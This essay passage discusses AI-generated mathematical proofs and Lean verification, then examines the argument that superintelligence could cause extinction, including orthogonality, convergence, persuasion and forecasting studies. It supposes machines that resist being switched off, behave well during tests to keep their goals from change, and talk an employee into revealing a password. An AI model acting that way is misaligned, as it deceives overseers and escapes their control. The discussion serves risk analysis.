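The checker in an interactive proof learns that the number is right, but not why. Mathematicians faced a similar situation in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the infinitely many possible maps to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, which a computer took more than a thousand hours to check. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that a proof assistant verified from beginning to end.

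Hardly anyone now doubts the theorem, but many mathematicians feel that the proof doesn't explain why four colours are enough. They understand the plan and could check any single case, but no one can take in all the cases together, so the computer's contribution was again one of resources.

The AI-generated proofs of 2026 are harder to follow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper was correct but had learned very little from it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read one of the October papers, about one of his favourite problems, and found it unintelligible.

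Bad writing could explain much of this. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that the Navier–Stokes proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Rewriting couldn't make the proof useful if the ideas themselves were beyond people. In AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo pointed to another loss, the account people can give of how they solved a problem, which he thinks is often worth more than the solution.

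The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. In a 2019 paper on unexplainability and incomprehensibility, he claims that advanced AI systems can't accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people won't understand some of the explanations the systems can give. A neural network's decision may depend on billions of numbers. A complete explanation would have to include them all, which would be too much for anyone to take in, and a simpler one would leave something out and so be partly wrong.

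This is a strong argument about how a machine reaches its decisions, but it also applies to people. No one can fully explain the brain activity that led Andrew Wiles to his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, yet other mathematicians understand the proof. A proof has to contain its own justification, so readers don't need to know how it was found. Yampolskiy's claim is more worrying for forecasts, medical recommendations and other decisions that come without one. A doctor may have nothing to check except the machine's track record.

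### What a Lean proof can show about a different logic

A Lean proof establishes that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms by Lean's rules, unless Lean has a bug. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they care about, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out. A formal proof can also be much longer than the original. OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture is 18 pages long, but a later Lean version is 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite.

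A Lean proof also doesn't show that the argument written for human readers is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give the example of a proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave Astra a false proof, which factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. (At *x* = 0 the expression is 1, but this product is −1.) Astra produced a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have thought the original proof was sound.

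They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean code needs five. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

A Lean proof therefore doesn't show how the machine reasoned. A model might reach a theorem by a process that no person would recognise as inference, and then write an ordinary proof of it. Lean would accept that proof just as it would accept a student's. People wrote Lean's rules, and those rules were enough to prove the theorem, so we can conclude that it didn't require a different logic and that the machine's advantage was in finding the proof.

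A machine with a stronger principle could state it in Lean as a new axiom, though people would still need a reason to believe it. Epoch AI's benchmark doesn't allow new axioms, since its checker accepts only proofs that use axioms from a fixed list. A machine with rules that conflict with Lean's could describe them in Lean, much as a classical mathematician can describe intuitionistic logic. Lean could then confirm that a conclusion follows by those rules, but not that the conclusion is true.

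Unsurprisingly, the verified results of 2026 contain no trace of a superior logic. Anything that depended on one would have failed the check, and a benchmark would have counted it as a mistake. To find such a logic, researchers would have to look at claims that a machine reliably gets right but can't prove in Lean. They would then have to rule out good guesswork and unstated axioms before crediting the machine with a new way of reasoning.

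## Which kind of superiority do the arguments about catastrophic risk need?

The best-known argument that superintelligence could destroy humanity doesn't mention its logic. It is about what a machine could do and what it would aim at, and it goes roughly like this:

1. **Growth.** People will build machines that far outperform them, perhaps because the machines improve themselves.
2. **Control.** People could not stop or correct such machines.
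3. **Orthogonality.** A machine with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake.
4. **Convergence.** Whatever its final goal, a capable machine would usually have reason to keep itself running, gather resources and protect its goal from change.
5. **Conclusion.** Such a machine might pursue a goal that leads to human extinction, and nobody could stop it.

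The growth premise requires machines better than people at designing machines. Faster chips, more copies and better search habits would all help, so more resources and better methods are enough to satisfy it. Thorstad doubts the premise because good ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances, but that objection concerns the speed of growth and applies to any kind of reasoning that produces it.

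The control premise needs a machine that outperforms the people trying to stop it at whatever the struggle involves, such as planning, persuasion or breaking into computers. Superior resources or methods would be enough here too. Orthogonality and convergence require no superiority. A weak chess program and a strong one both try to win, and a fairly unintelligent robot could work out that it can't fetch the coffee once someone has switched it off. No step of the argument depends on the machine having stronger axioms or a different logic, though either might make it harder to stop.

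The conclusion is only about what might happen, and orthogonality doesn't support a stronger one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers defend the thesis only as a possibility and then use it as if it made hostile machines likely.

### Does "intelligence" change its meaning halfway?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, claim that the argument about superintelligence equivocates, which means that it uses a word in one sense in one premise and in another sense in the next. "Bank" is used this way in the argument that banks lend money, and the Danube has two banks, so the Danube has two banks that lend money.

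"Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" reduces the argument for catastrophic risk to two premises: superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The paper argues that the first premise is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and that the second is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. People can also ask whether a goal is worth having, so a general superintelligence ought to be able to do that too.

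Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of intelligence in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, orthogonality looks doubtful, because someone brought up to count grains of sand could think about it and stop, and a far more intelligent machine could presumably do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the control premise looks doubtful. AlphaGo, for example, was superhuman at Go but couldn't consider anything beyond the board.

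A dangerous Go machine would have to reason about more than the game. Müller and Cannon imagine one that realises it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet defenders of the catastrophic risk argument assume that the machine never concludes that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to assume that the machine would reach the first set of conclusions but never the second.

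Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that all intelligence is instrumental. The machine could consider all these thoughts, but greater intelligence makes it less likely to accept false ones, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then "keeping a promise is better than breaking it" is false whenever the promise makes no difference to the game. If "wrong" means "forbidden by the Ten Commandments", the machine may agree that killing is wrong but not care.

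Häggström doesn't expect reflection to help, because the machine would judge any new goal by the one it already has. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to produce paperclips considers switching to protecting ecosystems. It works out which goal would lead to more paperclips, which is nearly always the one it has. One exception is blackmail. If a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine changes its goal, and offers 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does, changing the goal is the best way to get paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses examples that depend on the machine's surroundings to refute a strong version of orthogonality, which says that almost any goal and any level of intelligence can go together in every environment. The examples don't refute a weak version, which says only that they can go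 together in some suitable environment.

Häggström admits that his reply would fail if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. Even then, people might not be safe. Bostrom points out that if pleasure were all that mattered, a perfectly moral machine would have reason to turn human brains into something that produces more of it.

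The reply shows that a machine able to question its goal wouldn't necessarily give it up. But Häggström assumes that the machine has a stable final goal, which is part of the theory he is defending, and he concedes that this is a bit circular. He says people change their minds because they don't clearly know what their final goals are, if they have any. A machine that learned from human writing might be in the same position. Its goals could then change as it reflected, but we couldn't count on them to improve, since reasoning has led people to cruelty as well as away from it.

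The control premise can also be stated without requiring general intelligence in Müller and Cannon's sense. It needs only a machine that beats people at the activities that determine who is in control, however good or bad the machine is at ethics. Chalmers made a similar change to the growth premise when he replaced intelligence with particular abilities. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a highly capable instrumental machine might be a catastrophic risk if people designed or used it badly, although they deny that it would be a general superintelligence.

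### Would a more intelligent machine have more power?

A machine might reason better than anyone and still gain little control over the world. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject the picture of it as something like a separate species. They think the danger depends more on power, the ability to change the world, than on intelligence. People today have much the same brains as people 20,000 years ago but far more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge.

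Narayanan and Kapoor also made testable predictions that machines would do little better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, extra intelligence brings only a small advantage in two activities that would be very important for a machine seeking control. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, says these predictions have already been falsified or soon will be.

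The evidence on persuasion is more detailed. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) had people and a language model try to steer quiz takers towards right or wrong answers, and the model did better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then chose much stronger human persuaders for four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

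In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further AI moved it.

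| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them had eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

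The AI normally sent 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made it write at roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and groups that made more claims were more persuasive. So the AI's lead seems to come mostly from having more resources. The slowed AI's methods might have been better than the debaters' in some ways and worse in others, but the result can be explained without a superior way of reasoning.

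In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They found no lasting effect on donations from either AI or human persuaders. Participants were also paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes typing to a stranger, and people who hadn't agreed to this might close the chat window.

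These results are strong evidence that trained people are not close to the limit of persuasion by text. They are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction, because someone who changes their mind about a policy isn't acting against their own interests, and giving up a few pence is a small sacrifice.

Forecasting is closer. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027 (Metaculus 2026). On 5 September an AI program won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI programs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Entrants predicted things like the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The winning program's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates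 that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the Cup covers only four months. Good Judgment complains in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the leading AI companies haven't accepted its invitation to a proper contest with its certified Superforecasters. It has an obvious interest here, but it also raises a fair question about whether models copy market prices. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been given.

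AI may also be weaker at the forecasts that a machine seeking control would need most. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Planning requires answering such questions, because a planner has to compare what would happen under different choices.

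AI has roughly caught up with the best human forecasters but hasn't far surpassed them. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives odds of about 70 to 30 that it will. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* disagrees, placing forecasting near its ceiling, but expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most other things. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, attributes AI's advantage mainly to speed and capacity, since a model can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

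Narayanan and Kapoor's point about power has held up better than their predictions. As Hackenburg and colleagues say, a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness, and a persuasive machine doesn't automatically have an audience. But good forecasts can earn money, which can buy power. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, though it's hard to judge that result without knowing how many others tried something similar and lost.

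### Reasoning we can't follow, or ordinary mistakes at great speed

A machine that reasons quite ordinarily could do terrible harm if it had bad aims, or if it made ordinary mistakes very fast and in many places at once. It would not need to reason in ways nobody can follow, though warnings about superintelligence tend to bring such a machine to mind.

A clerk who makes 100 decisions a day and gets one in a million seriously wrong will make one serious mistake about every 27 years. Ten thousand copies of a program with the same error rate, each making one decision a second, would make 864 serious mistakes a day. Having several copies check each decision might not help much, because copies, unlike independent clerks, may all make the same mistake.

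The persuasion experiments contain a mild example. Participants were bad at noticing false claims, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. An AI model that was as truthful as a human persuader would still spread more falsehoods in each conversation because it made more claims.

If a machine's plans are beyond us, we may be able to predict the outcome but not the steps, as a beginner can expect to lose to a grandmaster without knowing how. Past accidents would be a poor guide to what the machine would do next. We would have to rely on results we can check without following the reasoning, such as formal proofs, and keep the machine from doing anything we could neither check nor undo. We would need to set these limits before running it, because we might not be able to correct a mistake afterwards.

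Ordinary mistakes are easier to prepare for. Testers can measure how often a system fails, and engineers can study earlier failures. Operators can limit how many copies run, how fast they act and what they have permission to change. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading automatically after a sudden fall in prices. Bad aims are harder to detect, because a machine might behave well during tests to stop the testers from changing its goal. Doing so takes only the modest foresight that the convergence premise describes, which people also show when they behave well at job interviews.

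To estimate the harm from ordinary mistakes, we need to know the machine's error rate, the number of copies, their speed and what they can affect. We don't need to know how the machine ranks against people, so the estimate doesn't depend on how we define superintelligence. It also doesn't assume that the machine's logic is superior to ours, so the danger is just as great if Jennings is right that the "super" is only in the equipment.

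Even the danger from reasoning we can't follow doesn't require a different logic. A plan might be too long for anyone to read, or depend on concepts that nobody has had time to learn, as seems to be true of some of the AI-generated proofs. A different logic would make things worse, but someone with a day to approve a million pages couldn't check them all even if every line were classically valid.

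### A list of abilities instead of a word

Since particular abilities do the work in the argument, its defenders could drop "superintelligence" and name the abilities:

1. People will build machines that are better at planning, persuasion, research and breaking into computers than anyone who might try to stop them.
2. Some of these machines will have aims that conflict with human survival.
3. They will have enough access to money, computers and people to act on those aims.
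4. So some of them may cause human extinction.

Researchers could investigate each premise separately. Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation would no longer apply, because nothing in the list depends on a single meaning of "intelligence". A separate premise would cover Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about power. The experiments on persuasion would be evidence about one ability, without anyone having to decide what they show about intelligence as a whole.

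But a list includes only the abilities its authors thought of. Nobody in 1900 would have included breaking into computers, and in another century there may be dangerous abilities with no name today. Bostrom's "virtually all domains" covers these without naming them. Adding "learning new skills quickly", the ability Goldfeder and colleagues would put first, makes up for much of what the list leaves out.

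Testers who work through a list of abilities may also miss what those abilities can do in combination. A machine that was only fairly good at persuasion and at using computers could pass a separate safety test on each, but it might still talk an employee into revealing a password and then use it to get into the company's systems.

A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would have few or no weaknesses that people could use to control it, and this is hard to express as a list of abilities. If a machine persuades well only by text, for example, people can require it to seek approval in person. The list could end with "and anything else people might use to stop it", but that phrase is about as vague as the word "superintelligence", which the list was meant to replace.
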